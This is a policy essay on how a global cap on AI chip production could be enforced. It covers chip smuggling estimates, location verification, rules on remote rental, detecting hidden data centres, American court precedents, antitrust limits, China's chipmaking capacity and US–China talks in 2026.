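In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that someone was apparently making CFCs again. The amount of CFC-11 in the air was still falling, but only about half as fast as before 2012, probably because emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year. Governments were reporting almost no production. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then visited Chinese companies that made foam insulation. Several admitted to using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked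 better than the legal alternatives.

Scientists next looked for the source using measurements from South Korea and Japan, where instruments detected more CFC-11 whenever the wind blew from eastern China. In 2019 the scientists traced 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to that region, mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China raided factories and tightened its controls, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen most of the way back to their level before the increase.

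The governments' production reports had shown nothing wrong because the illegal factories weren't in them. Scientists found the problem only because CFC-11 escapes into the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it. Similar measurements wouldn't reveal how many AI chips a country was making. AI chip factories release fluorinated gases from cleaning and etching, but so do factories that make ordinary chips and display screens.

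The discovery also came more than five years after emissions began to rise. That delay was tolerable for protecting the ozone layer, which takes decades to recover anyway. A secret AI project could train many models in five years, and by then its first chips might be near the end of their working lives.

After the discovery, China increased its monitoring of factories that produce carbon tetrachloride, the main ingredient of CFC-11. Watching those factories was easier than searching for every small workshop that might be mixing chemicals. Inspectors of AI chips could likewise track memory stacks and lithography machines from the start, since even a secret chip factory would have to get them from a supplier.

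## Chips outside the count: diversion, remote use and existing stocks

Even if inspectors counted every AI chip correctly as it left the factory, they wouldn't know who was using it a year later. The buyer might have passed it to someone the rules exclude, which officials call diversion, or rented it over the internet to a customer on another continent. The count would also miss the about 20 million AI chips that left factories before it began.

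Diverting chips, using them remotely or drawing on existing stocks does not strictly break a production cap, because the number of new chips stays the same. But governments that agreed on a cap would probably also want a say in who got the chips. They might divide them between countries, or allow them only in monitored data centres. The best evidence on how well such rules work comes from American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

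### How many chips smugglers take to China

CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would take hundreds of controlled AI chips into China that year, or possibly a few thousand. Estimates for 2024 are far higher. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the same think tank, gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, and the widely quoted figure of 140,000 is the middle of that range.

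Grunewald and Fist relied mostly on newspaper investigations to estimate how many sellers in China dealt in banned chips and how many chips each sold in a year. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though some listings were probably fake. They present the result as an extrapolation from known reports, not a total of confirmed cases.

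Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers 2024 and 2025 together and blends two estimates. The first starts with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, then scaled up the remainder on the assumption that journalists and investigators had found about a quarter of all diversion. The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handled.

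The first method gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. At the central estimate, smuggled chips would supply about a third of China's AI compute. Much of the uncertainty is about what share of smuggling cases comes to light. Epoch AI thinks it could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent, and based its central guess partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

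The figures of 140,000 and 660,000 are closer than they look. The first counts chips in one year, while the second counts H100-equivalents over two years and includes many B200s, which are more powerful than H100s. Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 alone is about 169,000 chips, which is close to the first figure, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch AI took some of its assumptions about sellers from Grunewald and Fist.

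Epoch AI estimates that 280,000 chips were diverted in 2025. In the hypothetical example of factory inspections, a company could hide about 21,000 chips a year. If the real figures are close to these, many more chips are diverted after leaving the factory than inspectors would miss inside it.

### The main cases

Prosecutors have proved only a small part of this in court. In the largest case, from March 2026, the US Justice Department accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors explicitly say only that $510 million worth of the servers reached China.

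In November 2025 the department indicted three Chinese nationals over shipments through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Soon afterwards it announced that it had shut down a $160 million operation involving H100s and H200s. A plea deal in a case against the company Hao Global indicates that 1,776 H100s probably reached China. Singapore's police arrested three people in early 2025 over AI servers worth $390 million.

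The most contested case is that of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and late 2025, but Nvidia's records of Megaspeed's sites covered only about 86,000. American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating the company for more than a year and have brought no charges so far. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says Nvidia has "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Epoch AI says that anywhere from none to all of the roughly 50,000 processors missing from Nvidia's records could have reached China.

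Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, called smuggling "just a fact", according to Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*. Kessler's position is much easier to defend. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers' profits from just three reported cases exceeded the $55 million the bureau had to enforce export controls in 2024. One American officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

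### How a cap raises the reward

Epoch AI says that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, although Grunewald and Fist found only small premiums in 2024. A production cap would probably widen the gap between smuggled and legal prices. In the hypothetical chip market described earlier, a cap of 5 million chips raised the price from $18,000 to $30,000. If buyers in a forbidden country pay 1.5 times the legal price, that cap raises a smuggler's margin from $9,000 to $15,000 a chip.

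Penalties would have to rise too. Smuggling stops paying when

F ≥ m(1 − p) / p

where m is the margin on each chip, p is the chance of getting caught and F is what a smuggler who is caught loses per chip. If p is a quarter, F has to be at least three times m. The cap in the example would therefore raise the necessary penalty from $27,000 a chip to $45,000. Even that assumes that everyone who gets caught pays, and many smugglers live where American courts can't reach them.

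A cap wouldn't always increase a smuggler's margin. If it added $12,000 to the price in both countries, a smuggler who bought chips at the legal price would still make $9,000 on each. But a thief would gain the full $12,000, and so would the owner of an old chip willing to sell it to anyone. A factory that secretly exceeded its quota would also gain, as the producers of hot oil did in Texas. Goods can also flow the other way when prices differ between two markets, as when cheap coffee from outside the coffee agreement leaked back into members' markets.

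Larger fines could at least pay for better information about smuggling. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would give informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines resulting from their reports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. If a smuggler were fined $45,000 for each of 10,000 chips, an informant would receive at least $45 million, which might persuade many warehouse managers to report smuggling. The bill still needed House approval.

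### Checking where a chip is

Inspectors could visit data centres and read serial numbers, but a chip can also help to prove its own location. Modern Nvidia processors hold a secret cryptographic key that identifies them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how a trusted server at a known place can send such a chip a signal and time the authenticated reply. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the distance d to the chip satisfies

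d ≤ vt / 2

where v is the speed of the signal, about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. A reply within 5 milliseconds to a server in Kuala Lumpur means that the chip is within 500 kilometres. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, because the signal would need at least 25 milliseconds to go there and back. (Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, it would need 17.)

Errors mostly make a chip look too far away, because a slow network can delay its response but nothing can make the response arrive faster than the signal can travel. The method works only if nobody has copied the chip's key. If a chip doesn't respond at all, it may be broken, switched off or in the wrong country, so someone still has to go and check.

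Nvidia introduced software of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the software. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start, which generations of chips it will cover or what will happen to companies that refuse, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). The software covers more than 100,000 processors so far, equal to about half a per cent of the world's stock of frontier AI chips.

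### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification for exported advanced AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a House version. Chipmakers would have to report credible information that a chip had gone to a forbidden place or user. The department would also study further safeguards.

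The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. By November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). In early December the last committee chairman whose consent it needed agreed to keep it in the final version (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). It wasn't yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

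Nvidia had objected that such a duty could make its chips less secure. In a 2025 post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware", its chief security officer argued that any secret way into a chip is a vulnerability criminals could find. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill rules out any reading that would require a kill switch. The fund, which campaigns for the bill, also points out that the chip's owner would control the location software, which would reveal nothing about the chip's work. The software would locate a chip to within about 50 miles. Owners already collect far more revealing data, such as each chip's power use.

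Trade associations said that nobody had tested the technology at a global scale, and that many data centres have no outside connection for it to use. The fund answers the complaint about connections well, because the bill accepts on-site audits instead. On scale, it says that Nvidia itself calls the software technically feasible and that prototypes work on H100s. Prototypes don't show that the technology would work across millions of chips owned by customers who may not want to cooperate, but the only way to find out whether it would is to start using it.

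The associations also feared losing sales to foreign competitors. That fear has some basis, since China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia in 2025 about possible backdoors in its H20 chips. The fund replies that Washington could allow more exports if it knew where the chips went. Lost sales and additional exports both seem plausible, and which effect is larger probably depends on how good Chinese alternatives become.

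The ban on kill switches would make a production cap harder to enforce. Inspectors could learn from location checks that a chip had disappeared, but whoever had it could keep using it. The checks would also miss many older chips. Nvidia designed its software for Blackwell processors first and was still examining options for earlier generations in late 2025, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*. Huawei's chips would fall outside the American law.

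### Renting chips from abroad

A location check does not detect a Chinese company renting processors in Malaysia, because the processors are in Malaysia. Such rentals were generally legal until November 2026. Epoch AI leaves them out of its smuggling estimate, so Chinese developers have had access to more compute than that estimate suggests.

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule against large rentals on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The bureau skipped the usual advance notice and comment, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The bureau will accept comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

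The rule depends on who the customer is. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The data centre can be anywhere in the world, and the total includes both linked data centres that share work and access provided through intermediaries.

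Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, they could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. Training DeepSeek's V3 model took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a customer just below the threshold could train a model of that size in about two months. The rule might stop a Chinese company from renting enough chips for a frontier model, but a treaty with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would need a much lower threshold.

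The rule also covers chips that are already installed. A foreign data centre that starts to provide restricted access needs permission, even if it bought the chips legally. Data centres that already served such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. Because a supplier is responsible for what it knows, it might prefer not to ask who a data centre's customers are. To try to prevent this, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use if the data centre won't provide information about its customers, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

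Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt but must report every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The rule also formally repeals the Biden administration's diffusion rule, including its exception for small orders.

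It's too early to know how well any of this works. Rentals are harder to check than physical shipments because the evidence is mainly in the accounts of cloud companies, which profit from them. Officials would have to work out who owns each large customer, and the bureau's record with smuggled hardware isn't encouraging. Other governments may provide more data. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

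A cap that divided chips between countries would have the same problem, because a country could use far more compute than its quota by renting from its neighbours. Governments would have to either accept this or record who used each data centre as well as who owned it.

### The chips that already exist

Even if every new chip went to an approved owner, the existing stock would remain. Epoch AI couldn't match about 4.5 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a specific company. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of those 4.5 million to owners in China. The rest belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones.

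A government can know who owns chips without knowing where they are. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 3 million chips, or 15 per cent of the stock. It was looking only for very large data centres that it could confirm from public sources. A government with access to sales records and the power to demand declarations would find many more. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that perhaps a million chips would still be unaccounted for.

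A limit on new production would help here, because the owner of hidden chips couldn't replace those that failed. If the owner started with a million hidden chips and a quarter of a million failed each year, none would be left after four years. But if better algorithms tripled what each chip could do every year, the 500,000 left after two years could do as much as 4.5 million could at the start. The hidden chips might therefore be most dangerous well before they all wore out.

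### Finding hidden data centres

To find hidden chips, inspectors would look for the heat they produce. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat that the building must remove. Removing that much heat takes large water-cooled equipment, often with rows of cooling towers that satellites can see. The computers fit into about 2,000 square metres. Among American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres, only 3 per cent have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building looks unusual.

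Smaller data centres look much more ordinary. The table's last column assumes that the chips run at 40 per cent of their top speed.

| H100s | Power | Typical cooling | Buildings with similar equipment | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings | About 1.5 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | About 2 weeks |
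| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 43 per cent of American commercial buildings | About 5 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten base the 10-megawatt figure largely on a single experiment by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below. Four is very few, and the largest drew only 3.2 megawatts, so the experiment provides little evidence about data centres between 3 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods that they don't publish.

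Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. A steady demand for 10 megawatts stands out to a power company, although factories and cryptocurrency miners can look similar. Researchers estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above that size, few enough to check one by one. There are perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of shops, cold stores and offices use about as much power.

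These results are for data centres that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal 10,000 H100s or, with difficulty, even 100,000.

### The enforcement breaking point

Each way of enforcing an agreement may eventually stop working as dangerous projects need less compute. Koopmanschap and Barten call the level of compute at which this happens the enforcement breaking point. They expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first. Inspectors can monitor a chip already under their control whether it belongs to a group of 100 or 100,000, but they have to find a hidden data centre before they can monitor the chips in it.

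Satellite searches become unreliable below about 10,000 H100s, assuming nobody conceals the chips. That many chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. A run that large would take about 40,000 H100s a full year, so satellites would have a good chance of finding an offender. Al Ramiah and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP, which about 400 H100s could reach in a year, and about 40 could reach Scher and colleagues' limit. Satellites would be almost useless against projects that small.

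Better algorithms push a project towards the breaking point. If a dangerous project needs N chips today, inspectors can find any group larger than B, and the need falls by a factor of a each year, then the time left is

T = ln(N / B) / ln(a)

If a dangerous project would need 100,000 chips (N), B is 10,000 and algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year (a), inspectors have about two years. If algorithms improve by a factor of only 1.73 a year, inspectors have about four. Nobody knows the true value of N, so T is uncertain too, but a tenfold error in N changes T by only two to four years.

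Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, building permits and people willing to talk to find clusters too small to detect by their power use. Scher and colleagues want to monitor every group of more than 16 H100s, which would include clusters this small, because 16 H100s draw only about as much power as a few electric ovens.

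## Legal power, rival producers and consent

Inspectors can't count chips in a factory or look inside a small data centre unless a law or treaty lets them in. A cap would most likely start in the United States, because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon are American. Congress could almost certainly limit how many AI chips they order. Getting Taiwan, South Korea and China to agree would be harder. By early December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to set up an emergency channel for AI accidents, but they had announced no limit on chips.

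### What American courts would allow

The government lost the first big case about paying producers to make less. In *United States v. Butler* (1936), the receivers of a bankrupt cotton company refused to pay the tax that funded payments to farmers for planting less, and the Supreme Court sided with them, six to three. The majority accepted that Congress may tax and spend for the general welfare, but considered farm production a matter for the states and thought Congress was using the money to buy control over it. Farmers could refuse the payments, but the majority reasoned that neighbours who accepted the money could then undersell those who refused.

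Today, Congress could probably pay chipmakers to produce less. The Supreme Court has never formally overruled *Butler*, but from 1937 it took a much broader view of what Congress may regulate. It also kept the part of *Butler* that lets Congress spend for the general welfare.

The broader view is clearest in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942). Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio dairy farmer, had a 1941 allotment of 11.1 acres of wheat but sowed 23. He sold some of the wheat, fed some to his animals, made some into flour for his family and kept the rest as seed. The government fined him $117, and he argued that Congress had no power over wheat that never left his farm. The justices unanimously disagreed, because the combined wheat of many farmers like Filburn affected the market even though his own hardly did. According to Teaching American History's *Wickard v. Filburn*, the quota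 covered wheat that a farmer used at home, and the penalty applied whether or not he meant to sell any.

Google therefore couldn't escape a quota by keeping its TPUs in its own data centres. Its case would be weaker than Filburn's because its chips make up a noticeable share of world supply. Most of them also come from Taiwan, which brings them under Congress's power over foreign trade. The Court has since ruled that Congress can't use its commerce power to regulate non-economic activity, such as carrying a gun near a school, but making chips is economic activity.

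Filburn also challenged the growers' vote approving the quota. In the 1941 referendum, 81 per cent of voting growers were in favour, but a lower court threw out the result because of a speech the Secretary of Agriculture had given beforehand. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. Congress wouldn't have to hold a vote among chipmakers, and doing so would probably be a bad idea. If designers voted in proportion to their output and a cap needed two-thirds support, Nvidia could block it alone.

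A government that took chips from their makers would have to pay for them. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a California family that grew and packed raisins. To support the price, a federal committee could require growers to hand over part of their crop without payment. It demanded 47 per cent in 2002–03 and 30 per cent the next year, and it exported the raisins, gave them away or otherwise kept them out of the ordinary market. When the Hornes refused to comply, the government fined them about $480,000, the market value of the raisins they withheld, plus a penalty of just over $200,000.

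Eight of the nine justices agreed that the committee was taking the growers' property. Three of the eight wanted a lower court to decide whether the growers had already received enough through higher prices, but the other five saw no need. The majority admitted that a limit on production might cost a grower just as much. The Constitution requires payment when the government takes goods, but not automatically when it limits their production. Truth on the Market's *Raisins, Takings, and the Regulatory State* (2015) treats this difference as regrettable and quotes Justice Sotomayor's dissent, which points out that the government could have imposed a quota and left growers with nothing for the raisins they couldn't sell.

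If the government let Nvidia make 5 million chips but required it to put 1 million of them in a public reserve, the government would owe Nvidia $30 billion, at $30,000 per chip. If the government instead limited Nvidia to 4 million chips, it would not automatically owe Nvidia anything.

A compulsory reserve would also be a poor way to limit output, because it doesn't cap how much producers make. Dorf on Law's *The Line Between Regulatory Takings and Physical Appropriations* (2015) argues that the raisin programme encouraged farmers to grow as much as possible, so that more would be left after the government took its share. That may overstate the effect, because a farmer who loses 47 per cent of every extra tonne also has less reason to grow it.

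A chipmaker could argue that a cap was strict enough to count as a taking of its property. Courts would consider how much the company lost, whether it had reasonably relied on the old rules when it invested, and what kind of measure the government used. Nvidia could point to its $390 billion of purchase commitments, but it would have trouble showing a loss if the cap raised its prices. TSMC would have a better claim if Congress closed its Arizona plant completely, although it might still be able to make phone chips there.

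The government could probably require chipmakers to share their production records as a condition of a licence. In *Horne*, it argued that the family had accepted the rules by choosing to sell raisins, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this because selling raisins isn't a benefit granted by the government. The Court distinguished a 1984 case in which pesticide makers had to disclose trade secrets to get a licence to sell dangerous chemicals. Lawyers would argue over which case is the closer precedent for AI chips.

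### Why chipmakers can't do it themselves

If Nvidia, AMD and Google agreed among themselves to make fewer chips, they would break American competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors to restrict output or fix prices, and courts don't ask whether the agreed limit was reasonable. A company can be fined $100 million or twice what it gained from the agreement, and managers can go to prison for up to ten years. Customers can also sue for three times what they overpaid. In the hypothetical chip market described earlier, cutting output from 8 million to 5 million raised the price by $12,000 a chip. Buyers would overpay by $60 billion a year and could claim $180 billion.

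Neither a good motive nor informal encouragement from officials would be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competition on price would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1940 it upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support the price, although they said federal officials had known and approved.

The memory makers would be especially nervous about price-fixing charges. In 2005 Samsung and Hynix, now SK Hynix, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing memory prices and agreed to pay fines of $300 million and $185 million. The European Union, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan also prohibit price fixing.

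A company can legally decide on its own to make fewer chips, and chipmakers can legally lobby together for a cap set by law. They could also obey a compulsory quota without conspiring. The Defense Production Act has let the president approve some voluntary agreements between companies and protect them from competition law, but Congress wrote it to help the country produce more in an emergency. A president who used it to limit production would probably be sued.

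### The law Congress would have to pass

No existing American law seems to fit a production cap. Export law lets the Commerce Department restrict what leaves the country and some of what foreign factories ship. In March 2026 officials drafted a rule that would have required American permission for nearly all AI chip exports worldwide, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Even that rule would not have limited how many chips American buyers could order.

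Import law comes closer, because the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. TSMC does its advanced packaging in Asia, so an import quota would, for now, limit nearly all the AI chips that reach American data centres. But companies would respond by packaging chips in the United States. Courts might also reject the quota, because since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress for any regulation of such great economic importance.

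Congress would therefore need to pass a new law. The law would have to define an AI chip, choose the unit of the cap, and cover imports as well as chips that companies make for themselves. It would have to settle who sets the level of the cap and on what grounds, and whether companies buy their permits or get them free. Inspectors would need a right to enter factories and a duty to protect trade secrets. The penalty for each extra chip would have to exceed the scarcity rent, or companies would break the cap and pay the penalty. The law should protect companies from competition suits only for obeying the cap, so that they could still be sued for agreeing on a tighter limit of their own.

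### American rules and foreign factories

American law can reach most AI chips through the companies that design them. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon use nearly all of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a limit on what these four may order would cover most production without regulating TSMC directly. But over time, foreign designers could take the manufacturing capacity that American companies had to give up.

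To stop that, Washington could use the foreign direct product rule, which brings goods made abroad under American export law if their makers used certain American technology, software or machines. Almost every advanced chip factory does. In 2020 the Commerce Department used the rule against Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying the company. In December 2024 the department extended the rule to HBM, which stopped Samsung and SK Hynix from selling most of their HBM to China.

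| Place | Companies | American leverage | Limits of that leverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan | TSMC | Its largest AI customers are American, and it uses American machines | Those customers have no other supplier of comparable size |
| South Korea | Samsung and SK Hynix | They use American machines and need permission to equip their factories in China | Without them, Micron would be the only large maker of HBM |
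| Netherlands | ASML | It makes the light sources for its best machines in San Diego | The Dutch government licenses the exports |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron and makers of wafer coatings | Some of their products contain American technology | They could replace some of it, and Japan makes its own export rules |

The rule covers shipping chips, not making them, so TSMC could legally stockpile chips it had no permission to sell. It probably wouldn't, but a country preparing to leave the agreement might want it to.

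Washington has so far used this power mainly against China, and allied companies kept most of their other customers, but a cap would reduce their sales to everyone. Chips are among the largest exports of both Taiwan and South Korea, and many Taiwanese believe the world's need for TSMC helps protect them from a Chinese attack. If Washington tried to impose a cap by threat alone, foreign companies would try to replace the American parts in their machines. Washington would probably do better to offer those companies' governments a share of the permit revenue and a say in setting the cap.

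Trade rules are a smaller obstacle. A GATT panel objected to Japan's informal limits on chip exports in 1988, but the GATT has an exception for national security. A government that capped production because it feared a catastrophe would invoke that exception.

### How many AI chips China can make

China's output of AI chips in 2026 is hard to establish because neither Huawei, its leading designer, nor SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, publishes production figures. Most public figures are forecasts from 2025. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C processors in 2026.

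Limited memory supply may have kept it well below that. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that CXMT, China's main DRAM company, could make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. A 910C needs eight, so this would be enough for 250,000 processors. Each does about three-quarters as much arithmetic as an H100, so together they would equal about 190,000 H100s, or 2 per cent of the computing power added worldwide in 2025. This isn't a firm upper limit, because Huawei had a stockpile of foreign memory and planned to use memory of its own design in newer chips.

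SMIC lacks extreme ultraviolet machines, so it has to expose the same layer several times with older ones, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Reuters reported that the Chinese project behind a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine in Shenzhen aims to produce working chips with it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The Council on Foreign Relations forecast in late 2025 that Huawei's chips would provide about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's that year, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei's output would grow, but the percentage would fall because Nvidia's output would grow faster, and a cap on Nvidia would remove that cause.

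Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said on 20 November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they can get with a licence, because they were trying to build their own supply. Bessent was defending his government's policy, and orders may be weak because Beijing wants its companies to buy from Huawei, even if China is short of chips.

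### Would a cap hand China the lead?

Opponents of a cap say that if America and its allies limit their chips, China will overtake them. Supporters usually reply that the United States already has several times as much computing power as China. That lead could survive a short cap, but China could overtake them during a long one.

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI compute. If so, China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The United States had about five times as much as China around the middle of that year. Suppose the United States starts with 10 million H100-equivalents and China with 2 million. China makes half a million in the first year and doubles its output every year after that, which is generous given its memory shortage. The table shows when China would pass the United States if the original chips last indefinitely,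 and if they wear out evenly over four years.

| American additions under the cap | If chips don't wear out | If chips last four years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Early in year 5 | During year 3 |
| 4 million H100-equivalents a year | Early in year 7 | Early in year 6 |

A cap that still allowed 4 million a year would therefore leave the United States ahead for at least five years, even if China ignored it. A complete halt would be much riskier, because old American chips would wear out without being replaced, while China's stock would consist mostly of new ones. China also couldn't keep doubling its output for seven years unless it solved its problems with memory and lithography. If it did, export controls wouldn't hold it back for long either.

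The comparison is less reassuring in other ways. American companies use much of their compute to serve customers, while a Chinese government that wanted to catch up could put most of China's compute into one project. Chinese developers can also copy published methods or steal a finished model. America's lead in AI is probably much smaller than its lead in chips, so a slowdown could erase the AI lead before the two countries' chip stocks were equal.

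Some people worry that a cap would also provoke China into spending more on chips. China has been trying to make its own for years because of export controls, so a cap might not change its plans much. But higher prices would help Chinese companies expand, as they helped the Dutch rubber growers.

China would benefit most from a cap that it didn't join. To get it to join, other countries would have to offer something, and the obvious formulas for setting quotas would each put one side at a disadvantage. If each country's quota matched its existing stock, China would accept a permanent disadvantage of about five to one. If the United States and China got equal quotas, the American lead would shrink every year. A deal might have to include something unrelated to the cap, such as access to better chips in monitored data centres.

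### Governments and companies since September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for three steps, which were outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. They didn't include a cap on chip production. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. Companies that coordinated by agreeing to offer customers less could violate competition law.

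The response from governments was discouraging. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown within days, saying America had to stay ahead of China. President Xi used a summit in New Delhi to promote a Chinese-led network for sharing open-source AI with developing countries. Amodei himself conceded that the United States and China might not be able to agree on a limit that each could verify.

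Two weeks later Xi visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They couldn't agree on a name for the talks, which the American text calls a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese text calls an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

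Even the incident channel needs more work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship could support. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes it reluctant to accept limits.

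Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the trip, Bessent said the talks would cover human control, warnings about incidents and ways to test advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards, he announced that both leaders wanted humans to take part in any major military decision involving AI. The Chinese state news agency reported that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

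Neither side appears to have offered to limit its chips at these meetings. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese access to American chips, and Bessent said the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. A cap would require the leaders to give up some of that competition. They might do so after a serious accident, but the talks so far give little reason to expect that they will.

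### Who would control the cap?

Some critics would object to a cap even if every government accepted it. Whoever controlled the world's supply of AI chips would have great power over the economy and, if AI keeps improving, over nearly everything else. A government could favour its supporters, deny its opponents computing power and cite the danger of AI as a reason never to give up control. These critics fear that this could lead to a permanent dictatorship and that some advocates of a cap overlook the risks of controlling AI. They worry most about imposing a cap while democracy is already weakening in many countries.

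AI chips are probably harder than uranium to control without invading people's privacy. Advocates often reply that governments already control uranium without becoming tyrannies, but uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can make sure that it goes to power stations without watching what people do with the electricity. An AI chip can work on a medical study, a private conversation or a dangerous new model. Some people with experience of chip export controls have looked for a technical way to detect only the dangerous uses while leaving everyone else's work private, and they doubt that one exists.

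This objection applies more to monitoring chips in use than to a production cap. Officials could enforce a cap by counting chips at fewer than 20 factories, without knowing how customers use them. In that respect, a cap is one of the least intrusive ways to limit AI. But most people who want a cap also want a chip registry and checks on large training runs.

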